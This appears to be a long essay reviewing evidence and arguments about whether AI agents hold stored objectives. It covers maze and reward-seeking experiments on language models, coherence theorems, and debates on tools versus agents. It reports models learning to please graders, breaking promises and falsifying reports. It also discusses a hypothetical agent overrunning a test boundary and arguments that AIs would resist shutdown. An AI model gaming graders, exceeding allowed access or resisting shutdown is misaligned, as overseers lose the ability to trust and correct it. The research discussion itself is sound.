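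A task can be hard without requiring an agent to plan as it acts. Chess is hard and has plenty of traps, yet a network can play it at grandmaster level by scoring one move at a time, if an engine has already done an enormous amount of searching during training. That preparation remains useful because the rules and aim of chess stay the same. It would work poorly if the task kept changing.

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) examines a trained network that turns images and instructions into robot movements, and reports that the network has learned a model of how the robot's actions change its surroundings. The evidence is weaker than for Sokoban because it rests on comparing probes at different points in the network, and a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

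So the critics were wrong if they meant that agents could do without plans and models however varied or unforgiving their tasks. They were closer to the truth about the form of those plans and models, since none of these networks contains a list of logical statements or a written plan. The evidence for a stored objective is weaker than the evidence for plans and models. There is no sign of one in the CoinRun actor, and the Sokoban network's objective is largely built into its connections. The theorem leaves open whether an agent would come to have goals of its own, because it assumes an agent that accepts goals from outside and shows only what such an agent must know. Language-model agents are the most familiar systems that accept goals in this way, usually as written requests.

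## Language-model agents: plans, persistence and consistency

A language-model agent usually receives its goal as a few sentences of ordinary English. Its main component is a language model, a network that produces text piece by piece. Developers first train the network to predict existing text and then adjust it, partly by reinforcement learning. An ordinary program connects the model to tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. The program passes the goal to the model. If the model's reply calls for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and passes the longer text back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches some limit.

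Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a website that shows the wrong date. The agent may start by writing a list: reproduce the fault, find the code that formats dates, correct it, run the tests. While reproducing the fault, it finds that the date is wrong only for visitors in Australia, so the formatting code is probably fine. It replaces the second step with "check how the server handles time zones". After the repair, a test fails in another part of the site, and the agent adds to the list. By the end, it may have replaced most of the original list while still working on the same request.

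### A written plan as a resource

A language-model agent's list of planned steps affects what happens next only because the model processes it again, along with the request and the tool results, whenever it produces a reply. No mechanism carries out the list, as one would a STRIPS plan. The list's role is close to Suchman's view of plans as resources for action. She studied people using a photocopier, so extending her view to these agents is an analogy that her study did not test.

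A language-model agent's plan leaves details to be settled during the work, which was Suchman's main point about human plans. "Run the tests" doesn't specify which tests, or what to do if one of them never finishes, so the agent has to decide from what the tools return. Agre and Chapman suggested that using one's own plan is much like following someone else's, and this is almost literally true of these agents. The network's weights don't change during the task, so the agent's record of its earlier intentions is the text, and the model reads its own list in the same form as a list from the user.

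An agent could write a sensible list of steps and then do exactly what it would have done without one. Researchers could test this by editing the list halfway through a task and checking whether the agent's behavior follows the edit, much as Bush and colleagues altered the routes represented inside a Sokoban-playing network.

Whatever happens to the plan, the agent still has a stored objective, because the request is in the text that the model processes at every step. Given a different request, the same network does something else. Dias Ferreira points out that most current agents start working only when a request, a schedule or another event triggers them. They work out how to do a task, but not whether anything needs doing. Their persistence comes partly from the surrounding program, which keeps calling the model until the task is finished. An agent may work through the night because of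 a loop in that program, rather than because of any lasting aim in the network.

### Looking for a goal in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of a goal both in an agent's behavior and inside its network. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a square grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The 300 grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes, and the model was run ten times on each. Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole grid because even the most advanced language models did badly when they could see only part of it. Failures under those conditions would have been better evidence about ability than about goals.

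The share of the agent's moves that lay on a shortest route to the goal fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. The agent made no wrong moves on open floors, but only 66.6 percent of its moves were right in the densest mazes. Mirroring the grid, rotating it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference. An agent that had learned a direction instead of a goal, like the CoinRun agent, would have failed these tests.

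Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

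The game-playing agent that collected too many keys in Langosco and colleagues' experiments had at least earned reward by using keys. GPT-OSS-20B turned aside for a useless key, which an agent that judged moves only by how quickly they led to the goal would never have done. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training led GPT-OSS-20B to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. The goal strongly influences the model's behavior, but it isn't the only influence.

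Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began its written reasoning. The best probes identified about 70 to 75 percent of the squares. On average, they located the agent and the goal to within two steps, even on the largest grids, but they recovered the walls less accurately.

The reconstructed maps may explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but the reconstructed map can't be quite what the agent was using, because overall 86.9 percent of its moves were right on the real grid and only 82.5 percent on the reconstructed one.

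Arghal and colleagues also tried to recover the agent's next ten moves. The table shows how often their best decoder got the first move right and how often it got all of the first five right.

| Activity taken from | First move | First five moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the written reasoning | 41.5% | 7.3% |
| After the written reasoning | 66.5% | Below 7.3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0.1% |

The written reasoning seems to shift the network's activity from a rough longer plan toward the next move. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because real paths often run straight for several squares.

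Changing the plan in the Sokoban network changed the route, but Arghal and colleagues could not show as clear an effect. When they changed the activity of a single layer at the points in the text where the probes had read the map and the plan, it had no effect. The agent's moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the grid itself or just before the answer. Altering every layer at the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. The model therefore contains information about a map and a plan, but whether it uses that information in the way the probes suggest remains open.

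### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

The prompt supplied the goal in the maze. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that the prompt had not supplied. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. More capable models chose more consistently, and a single utility function fit their choices better.

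A maximizer would show the same pattern, but the fitted function is an ascribed objective that summarizes answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes. If the function also predicted how an agent uses its tools midway through a long task, that would be much better evidence that something like it guides the agent.

Errors on actual tasks give a less orderly impression. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

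error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

The table shows this calculation for a made-up multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. It uses squared error, one of three versions of the measure that Hägele and colleagues tried.

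| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| B 90%, A 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.1 |
| A 40%; B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance.

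Harder tasks also take longer, which could explain why errors are more incoherent in longer attempts. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or programming task. The longer attempts were about as successful, but their errors were clearly more incoherent. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and it slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The incoherence therefore seems to be related to something about the attempts that happen to run long, which Hägele and colleagues did not identify.

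In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a more controlled experiment that came closer to the idea of a maximizer, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They improved faster at heading for the right point than at staying on course over many steps.

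Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Part of their reasoning is mathematical. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next, and dynamical systems that optimize a fixed objective are vanishingly rare. That rarity is weak evidence about what training will produce, because training does not pick systems at random and can produce other vanishingly rare systems, such as those that play grandmaster chess.

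The measurements are also weaker evidence about goals than they appear. In the last row of the table, error-incoherence is 0.9 even though every mistake is the same. With squared error, whenever a model gives either the right answer or a single wrong one, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers. A model that cheated in one run out of ten, always in the same way and for the same purpose, would therefore count as highly incoherent. Varied errors are also compatible with a stable goal, as when a beginner at chess tries to win every game but loses each one differently.

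The results count against the assumption that capability alone makes an agent reliable at carrying a goal through a long task. All the models came out in 2025 and have stronger successors, so the levels of incoherence are probably out of date, but the link between incoherence and length appeared in every model family tested.

Averaging 32 answers from o4-mini removed most of the variance, as statistical theory predicts. An agent acting in the world often can't average over repeated attempts, because it can't undo its actions. Other ways of catching errors might help, such as checking results and revising the plan.

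Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that when training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

### Learning to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. A model counts as a reward-seeker only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so the CoinRun agent, which simply ran right, would not count.

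As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave alike. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believes:

1. They described an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The preferences were deliberately trivial at first, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code.
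2. A language model turned each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and blog posts.
3. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two parties had swapped preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the results.

The documents described only what each party preferred and not how any AI had behaved, so the model had no example to copy. Højmark and colleagues needed the second party because a model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. If R is the rate at which the model uses double quotation marks, then

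gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, three versions of gpt-oss-120b were trained, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned toward the grader.

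They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader increased from the early versions to the late ones, though the increase was clear in some sets and mixed in others. The model's preference changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

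Højmark and colleagues also tested a less trivial case than quotation marks, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

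| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was exposed to any documents as in the 87 percent condition, so the drop to 9 percent is the notable result. The late version usually kept its promises when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the leadership in that world wanted the task finished.

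This is an unusual kind of stored objective, judged by what it takes to change what counts as success. Pengi's builders would have had to rewire it to give it another aim. In the late version of o3, a new belief about the grader was enough to change the behavior, because "do what the grader rewards" does not specify what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, as well as several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the change.

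Some evidence also comes from a model's internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

It is harder to determine whether reward-seeking is a final goal. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these motives, since both lead to the same behavior while a grader is present. They also treat reward-seeking as specific to certain kinds of task rather than as a general trait. A model may think about graders when it writes code and hardly at all in an ordinary chat.

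Targets other than reward would also fit the evidence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motivations that training could favor. One model might seek reward over a whole training episode, while another might seek the return from each individual action. These motivations would look much the same on most tasks, and Redwood Research does not expect real models to have any of them in a pure form. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to an effort to score well. On that description, Hägele and colleagues and Højmark and colleagues could both be right, because a tendency can grow during training and still show up in only some of a model's actions.

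### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

A trait can become more common in training although the grader never looks for it. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far reward and the trait go together. Suppose that half of a model's answers begin with a summary, and that these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so if answers become more common in proportion to their reward, the share with a summary rises by 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent. The grader may be rewarding accuracy alone, and accurate answers may just happen to begin with summaries more often.

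*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates, in a very small policy consisting of a table of possible actions, that a trait can spread during training without being rewarded. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, not on the trait. The trait spread when it tended to accompany high quality and declined when it tended to accompany low quality. So the spread of a behavior during training does not show that the model has adopted it as an objective.

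Seeking reward has an advantage over most such traits because it can help in every environment. If 1,000 rounds of training are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can help in 100 rounds. If they are split among 500 kinds, it can help in only two. Working out what the grader wants can help in all 1,000 rounds in either case. Similarly, in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, internal search became worthwhile once there were too many situations to prepare for one by one.

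*Physics of RL* turns this into a mathematical toy model and proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that starts out very rare can still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial frequency against diversity, so each tenfold drop in initial frequency requires multiplying diversity by about the same factor.

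*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote the Apollo Research paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

The argument for varied training applies to any general strategy, though, not just reward-seeking. Arithmetic and careful reading of instructions are useful in many environments, and doing what the user intends would work nearly everywhere if graders always rewarded it. Reward-seeking gets its advantage from cases where graders reward something other than what the user intends, because training then pushes directly against doing what the user wants. Greater variety may make such cases harder for developers to find and remove.

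Højmark and colleagues' results with models that had learned to cheat fit this account. Further training that rewarded cheating on tests raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on a choice of coding style unrelated to cheating. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

### Harm in pursuit of an assigned task

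An agent can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into a simulated company's computers, but a setup mistake connects the agent to the internet. The agent finds signs that it has reached a real company's computers, but it discounts them and continues because its instructions describe a simulation.

None of this would require the agent to have a final goal of its own. The assigned task supplies the objective, and the agent needs only enough skill and persistence to pursue it into places the testers never meant it to go. An observer who looked only for a hidden aim, such as gaining power, would find none and might call the agent safe.

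Such an agent would also be a poor improviser by Suchman's standards, because it would act on a description of its situation despite having evidence that contradicted that description.

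## From behavior without a stored objective to predictions about advanced AI

If a machine can behave competently without a stored objective, perhaps nobody should expect advanced AI to maximize one. Suchman, Agre and Brooks never set out this inference step by step, but a sympathetic reader could reconstruct it as follows:

1. A machine can behave competently without a stored objective.
2. A machine without a stored objective is not maximizing anything.
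3. Neither training nor competition will turn such machines into maximizers as they become more capable.
4. When a machine's purposes are built into its skills, nobody can replace them with an arbitrary objective and keep the skills.
5. Therefore, there is no good reason to expect advanced AI to maximize an objective that could be anything.

Each premise denies a different claim that people who fear maximizers might hold: that competence requires a stored objective, that capable behavior amounts to maximizing something, that training or competition pushes machines toward maximizing, or that the objective could be anything. They don't need all four, and giving up the first doesn't weaken their case much. That claim is false for modest tasks, since Herbert fetched a soda can and Pengi killed bees without a stored objective. It is more plausible for a machine that takes on whatever task someone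 gives it, because the machine has to register the task somehow. Either way, their prediction about advanced AI survives if some process turns machines without stored objectives into machines with them.

### From buried goals to a utility function

In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described how a system without an explicit goal could come to state one. He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, and even if the goal is buried in an algorithm. If such a system can predict the effects of its actions and change its own software, it has reason to study itself and work out what its goals are, because a bad change could spoil everything it does afterwards. It can also predict that its later versions will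 make further changes, so it has reason to state its present goals explicitly so that those changes continue to serve them.

If it has several goals, such as playing both chess and checkers, it also needs a way to weigh them against each other. Omohundro expects it to settle on a utility function, because an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and gain nothing. His example is a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose this traveler starts in Chicago with $100 and will pay $10 for any move to a preferred city. The first $10 buys a trip to New York, the second a trip to Memphis, and the third a trip back to Chicago. After ten moves the traveler has spent all $100 and is in New York, the same city the first move reached for $10.

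Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the traveler's preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher one than Chicago, and Chicago a higher one than Memphis.

Omohundro argues that business competition and natural selection act only on the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that examines its own design could look for every possible weakness, and so become more consistent than people or animals. Once it has a utility function, he expects it to protect that function from change, acquire resources and resist attempts to turn it off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) illustrates the last point with a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares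 found such arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and tried to formalize them mathematically.

Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to Pengi or Herbert, because neither could predict what a change to its own design would do. It could apply to a language-model agent, which can read and rewrite software. But Omohundro assumes that the system is trying to accomplish a goal. He explains how an implicit goal might become explicit, but doesn't settle whether a system that merely behaves well has a goal at all.

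### Inconsistencies an agent can afford

Having no circular preferences is also not enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions, and Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them refers to exploitation. The same is true of several other theorems that AI safety writers have cited as proof that an agent must either maximize expected utility or throw away something it values. Connecting von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with exploitation requires a money pump for each condition.

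Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give the album the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

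A trader might try to exploit the gap. She has the egg and a dollar, and he offers her the album for both. She doesn't prefer keeping them, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg alone for the album. If she accepts again, she is a dollar poorer.

She can protect herself by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that an agent with this policy is immune to every money pump against incomplete preferences. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

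Continuity, another of the four conditions, rules out treating one outcome as so bad that no risk of it is acceptable. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be unwise, but no trader can guarantee that the agent ends up worse off.

Even where a money pump exists, avoiding it may not be worth the trouble. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If one director ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. To profit from this, a rival would have to know the directors' rankings and control what they vote on. Deceiving them about the projects would be easier. Similarly, a machine's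 designers could put their effort into teaching it to recognize fraud instead of perfecting its preferences.

Self-improvement doesn't remove the difficulty. If the traveler with circular preferences designed a successor that preferred Memphis to Chicago, the successor would pay $10 to go from Chicago to Memphis and end up worse off by the traveler's own preferences.

These objections defeat the claim that a capable agent must maximize expected utility, but they are less reassuring about how the agent would behave. The woman with the preferential gap would still resist a thief who tried to take the egg or the album.

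### A utility function for any behavior

There is also a sense in which every agent maximizes utility, however foolishly it behaves. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, starts with any policy at all and constructs a utility function for it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and the agent receives utility at every step. The policy gives it 1 each time, the most any policy can give, so the policy is optimal. This assumes that all runs have the same length. Otherwise, a robot whose policy is to switch itself off after three steps could get more utility by staying on.

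By this standard, the traveler who flies in circles is a perfect maximizer, because ten flights earn ten points and stopping in New York after the first earns only one. So is a robot that only twitches on the floor, yet it has no reason to acquire resources or resist shutdown. Shah therefore concludes that an agent is not goal-directed in any worrying sense just because a utility function fits its behavior.

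Shah's function is an ascribed objective with no predictive value, because writing it down requires already knowing everything the agent would do. It also casts doubt on Korinek and Balwit's claim that one can translate back and forth between an agent's goals and its actions, since the same actions can fit many goals. For example, a flight from Chicago to New York fits both a wish to be in New York and a wish to make exactly that flight.

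So capable behavior does maximize a utility function if that function can be any function of complete histories, but this does not imply that the behavior is dangerous. The claim is more informative if the utility function can depend only on outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) takes this approach for a world without chance, in which the agent cares only about the state at some final time.

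Suppose all that matters is which room a robot is in at the end of the day. It could reach either the kitchen or the study from both the hall and the porch, but it ends up in the kitchen when it starts in the hall and in the study when it starts on the porch. A maximizer would do this only if it valued the two rooms equally, so the robot's behavior counts against the claim that it prefers the kitchen.

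This requires the extra assumption that the agent values outcomes rather than particular ways of behaving. No theorem about consistency can establish that assumption, but training might make it true. Developers reward models for winning games or passing tests, and a policy of going around in circles would usually score badly. Shah disputes only the inference from intelligence to goal-directedness, and leaves open the possibility that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents.

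### Tools, services and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure and shows the result to the user, who can ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs, partly for economic reasons. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, and a person who must approve every action slows the machine down. If a trading program and its human supervisor each take one second per decision, making the program infinitely fast would only double the pair's speed. The supervisor also becomes less useful as the program improves. When people began playing chess with computer assistance, grandmasters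 chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, the human players' mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. Researchers who can stop a trial as soon as the answer is clear often need only a fraction of the data that a trial of fixed size would. A network can similarly gain from choosing which examples to learn from, how long to compute, or which experiment to run next. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so if it has enough data to learn when advice is best, it should never do worse than a tool.

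The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. The argument about intelligence is a weaker reason to expect maximizers, because a system can choose its training examples without pursuing anything in the outside world.

Tools may also recommend that they be turned into agents. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool itself may be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

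But the contrast between tools and agents differs from the one Brooks cared about. Karnofsky's tool uses a stored scoring rule to find the highest-scoring action but does not take it, while Herbert acted without a person's approval and had no scoring rule. Competition that favors unsupervised action will therefore favor stored objectives only if they make machines better at acting, which they probably do when customers want one machine to do many different things.

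Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, offered an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a collection of separate services, each developed for a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some services would help develop others. Together they could do what people expect of a superintelligent agent, without any single system pursuing a goal across all of them. Drexler was not dismissing the danger of agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he takes its importance for granted.

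Gwern's argument is strong against services that only give advice, but much weaker against bounded services that act. A program that repairs a website and then stops is an agent by Gwern's definition, and it could also be one of Drexler's services. Removing human approval from each step doesn't require a single agent that does everything and never stops. Competition could still produce such an agent if coordinating many services were slower than giving one agent a broad goal.

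### How strong the pressure toward coherence is

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that some utility function fits any behavior but thinks Shah overlooks what happens inside an inconsistent system. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), she describes an assistant program that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and finally saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits, so its user pays $6 a week for morning classes they cannot attend.

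This exact sequence of purchases might have been the program's goal. But suppose the program has separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weights them differently each time. It may then correct itself, its makers may correct it, or a more consistent competitor may replace it.

Grace expects such corrections to produce a less wasteful version of the same thing. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one elaborate sequence of trades. It will also be more effective at getting what it favors, because it no longer undoes its own work. Greater coherence would therefore tend to make it more goal-directed in the worrying sense, although no theorem guarantees this.

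Grace questions how strong the pressure is. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, though engineers can change machines much faster than evolution changes people. She also thinks it is unclear whether a genuinely inconsistent creature should, by its own preferences, want to become consistent. If a system has nothing like preferences, only a tendency to behave in certain ways, the coherence arguments don't obviously apply to it.

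Most of Brooks's robots seem to be systems of that kind. Grace adds, however, that the preferences of a machine's makers can create similar pressure. The robot vacuum cleaner that shuttles between two clean squares has no preference about electricity, but its owner would rather buy one that stops and saves power. A designer could make it stop by adding one rule and a little memory. Pressure against waste thus brings a machine closer to its design objective, whether or not the machine stores that objective.

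The evidence from trained systems is also mixed. Reinforcement learning made o3 more inclined to side with its grader, while language models' errors became less consistent in longer attempts.

### Replacing the objective and keeping the skills

Even if the pressure does produce maximizers, they might not be able to maximize arbitrary goals. The idea that they could comes most naturally from machines like STRIPS, which keep all their skills when someone replaces the goal. By contrast, Pengi rewired to protect bees would have kept its visual operations but lost its skill at attacking them.

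Skill and purpose are even harder to separate in an example from Dias Ferreira. A personal assistant notices a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The warning should come first, unless the messages report that a child is on the way to the hospital. Most of the assistant's skill lies in judging what matters to this user. If it served the user's employer instead, it might read the messages as well as before, but its judgments of urgency would be wrong for the new job.

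These cases support the premise that replacing a built-in purpose means losing some skills, but they don't show that the purpose must be sensible. The parcel cart's compiler would have accepted a perverse goal too, and developers can train a network on almost any reward they can measure, giving it skills that suit that reward. So the objective can be arbitrary when someone builds the machine, even if it is hard to replace afterwards. That difficulty may make matters worse, because people who discover that they chose badly can't fix the mistake by changing a single line of code.

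Some of a machine's purposes may also be easier to replace than others, as Allen's destination was. In *ricraz's shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests studying how simple rules combine into larger subagents that become more goal-directed toward the top of the hierarchy. Language-model agents roughly fit this description, since a new request redirects nearly all their skills while habits such as picking up useless keys persist.

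Competition might narrow the range of objectives. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might change its own utility function in order to bargain, threaten or resist blackmail more effectively. Suppose that a thief could take 100 paperclips from a paperclip maximizer, and that punishing the thief would use up another 150. The thief has no reason to fear punishment, because it would only add to the maximizer's loss. If the maximizer visibly changes itself to value revenge more than 150 paperclips, its threat to punish the thief becomes credible, and it may never have to carry out the threat. Omohundro mentions the same kind of commitment as an exception to his rule that AIs will preserve their utility functions.

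Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function. They see a conflict with the orthogonality thesis, but that thesis is about what is possible in principle, so it is compatible with convergence under competition. Such convergence matters more for predictions, and it isn't especially comforting, since a utility function suited to threats and bargaining need not include any concern for people.

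### Mitchell's argument from embodied cognition

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questions whether intelligence and goals can be separated in the way that fears of a goal-maximizing superintelligence require. She draws on research into embodied cognition, which treats thinking as dependent on having a body and acting in the world. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests pure rationality can be separated from them. On this view, anyone who imagines a superintelligence with one crude goal is assuming that intelligence would still work without much of what it depends on.

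Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that the thesis is only about what is possible. Facts about how human minds work do not show that every intelligent machine must work the same way, and chess engines already combine great skill with a goal much narrower than any person's. Mitchell could answer that a chess engine's skill is equally narrow.

Her argument is stronger against the prediction that advanced AI will have crude goals. Developers train language models on human writing, and a model that learns what people know may also adopt some of their concerns. But it could learn to describe those concerns accurately without acting on them.

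### The critics on AI risk

Brooks has relied on a similar connection between understanding and behavior. In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, he rejected the idea that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve goals people had given it, yet be unable to understand the problems it was causing for people. He also expected powerful AI to develop gradually enough for people to adapt. In 2024 he was still warning that people overestimate what generative AI can do.

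Russell replied to Brooks in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if the best plan for achieving the goals people set causes them problems, the goals must have left out something they value. The machine may understand this perfectly well, but its objective doesn't include what they left out. Russell's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

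This is a good answer about a machine that maximizes a stored objective. It doesn't apply to Allen, and it is less conclusive about a language model whose training may also have given it some tendency to avoid harming people. Brooks would need to show that a machine that understands human concerns will act on them, because understanding doesn't guarantee that.

Chapman takes the dangers of AI more seriously. In *Better without AI* (2023), he argues that the familiar picture of an autonomous agent with humanlike goals is misleading, and that people should worry more about the power AI creates. One of his main examples is the software social media companies use to choose what to show their users, which he thinks has already done serious damage to politics and culture.

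Suchman focuses on the people who build and use the technology. In *The Uncontroversial 'Thingness' of AI* (2023), she objects to discussing AI as a single, definite thing, because this obscures the particular technologies involved and the interests behind them. She has also opposed autonomous weapons, arguing in part that telling combatants from civilians requires an understanding of the situation that nobody can fully specify in advance. The designers of the copier she studied had a milder version of this problem when they tried to anticipate what a user might be doing.

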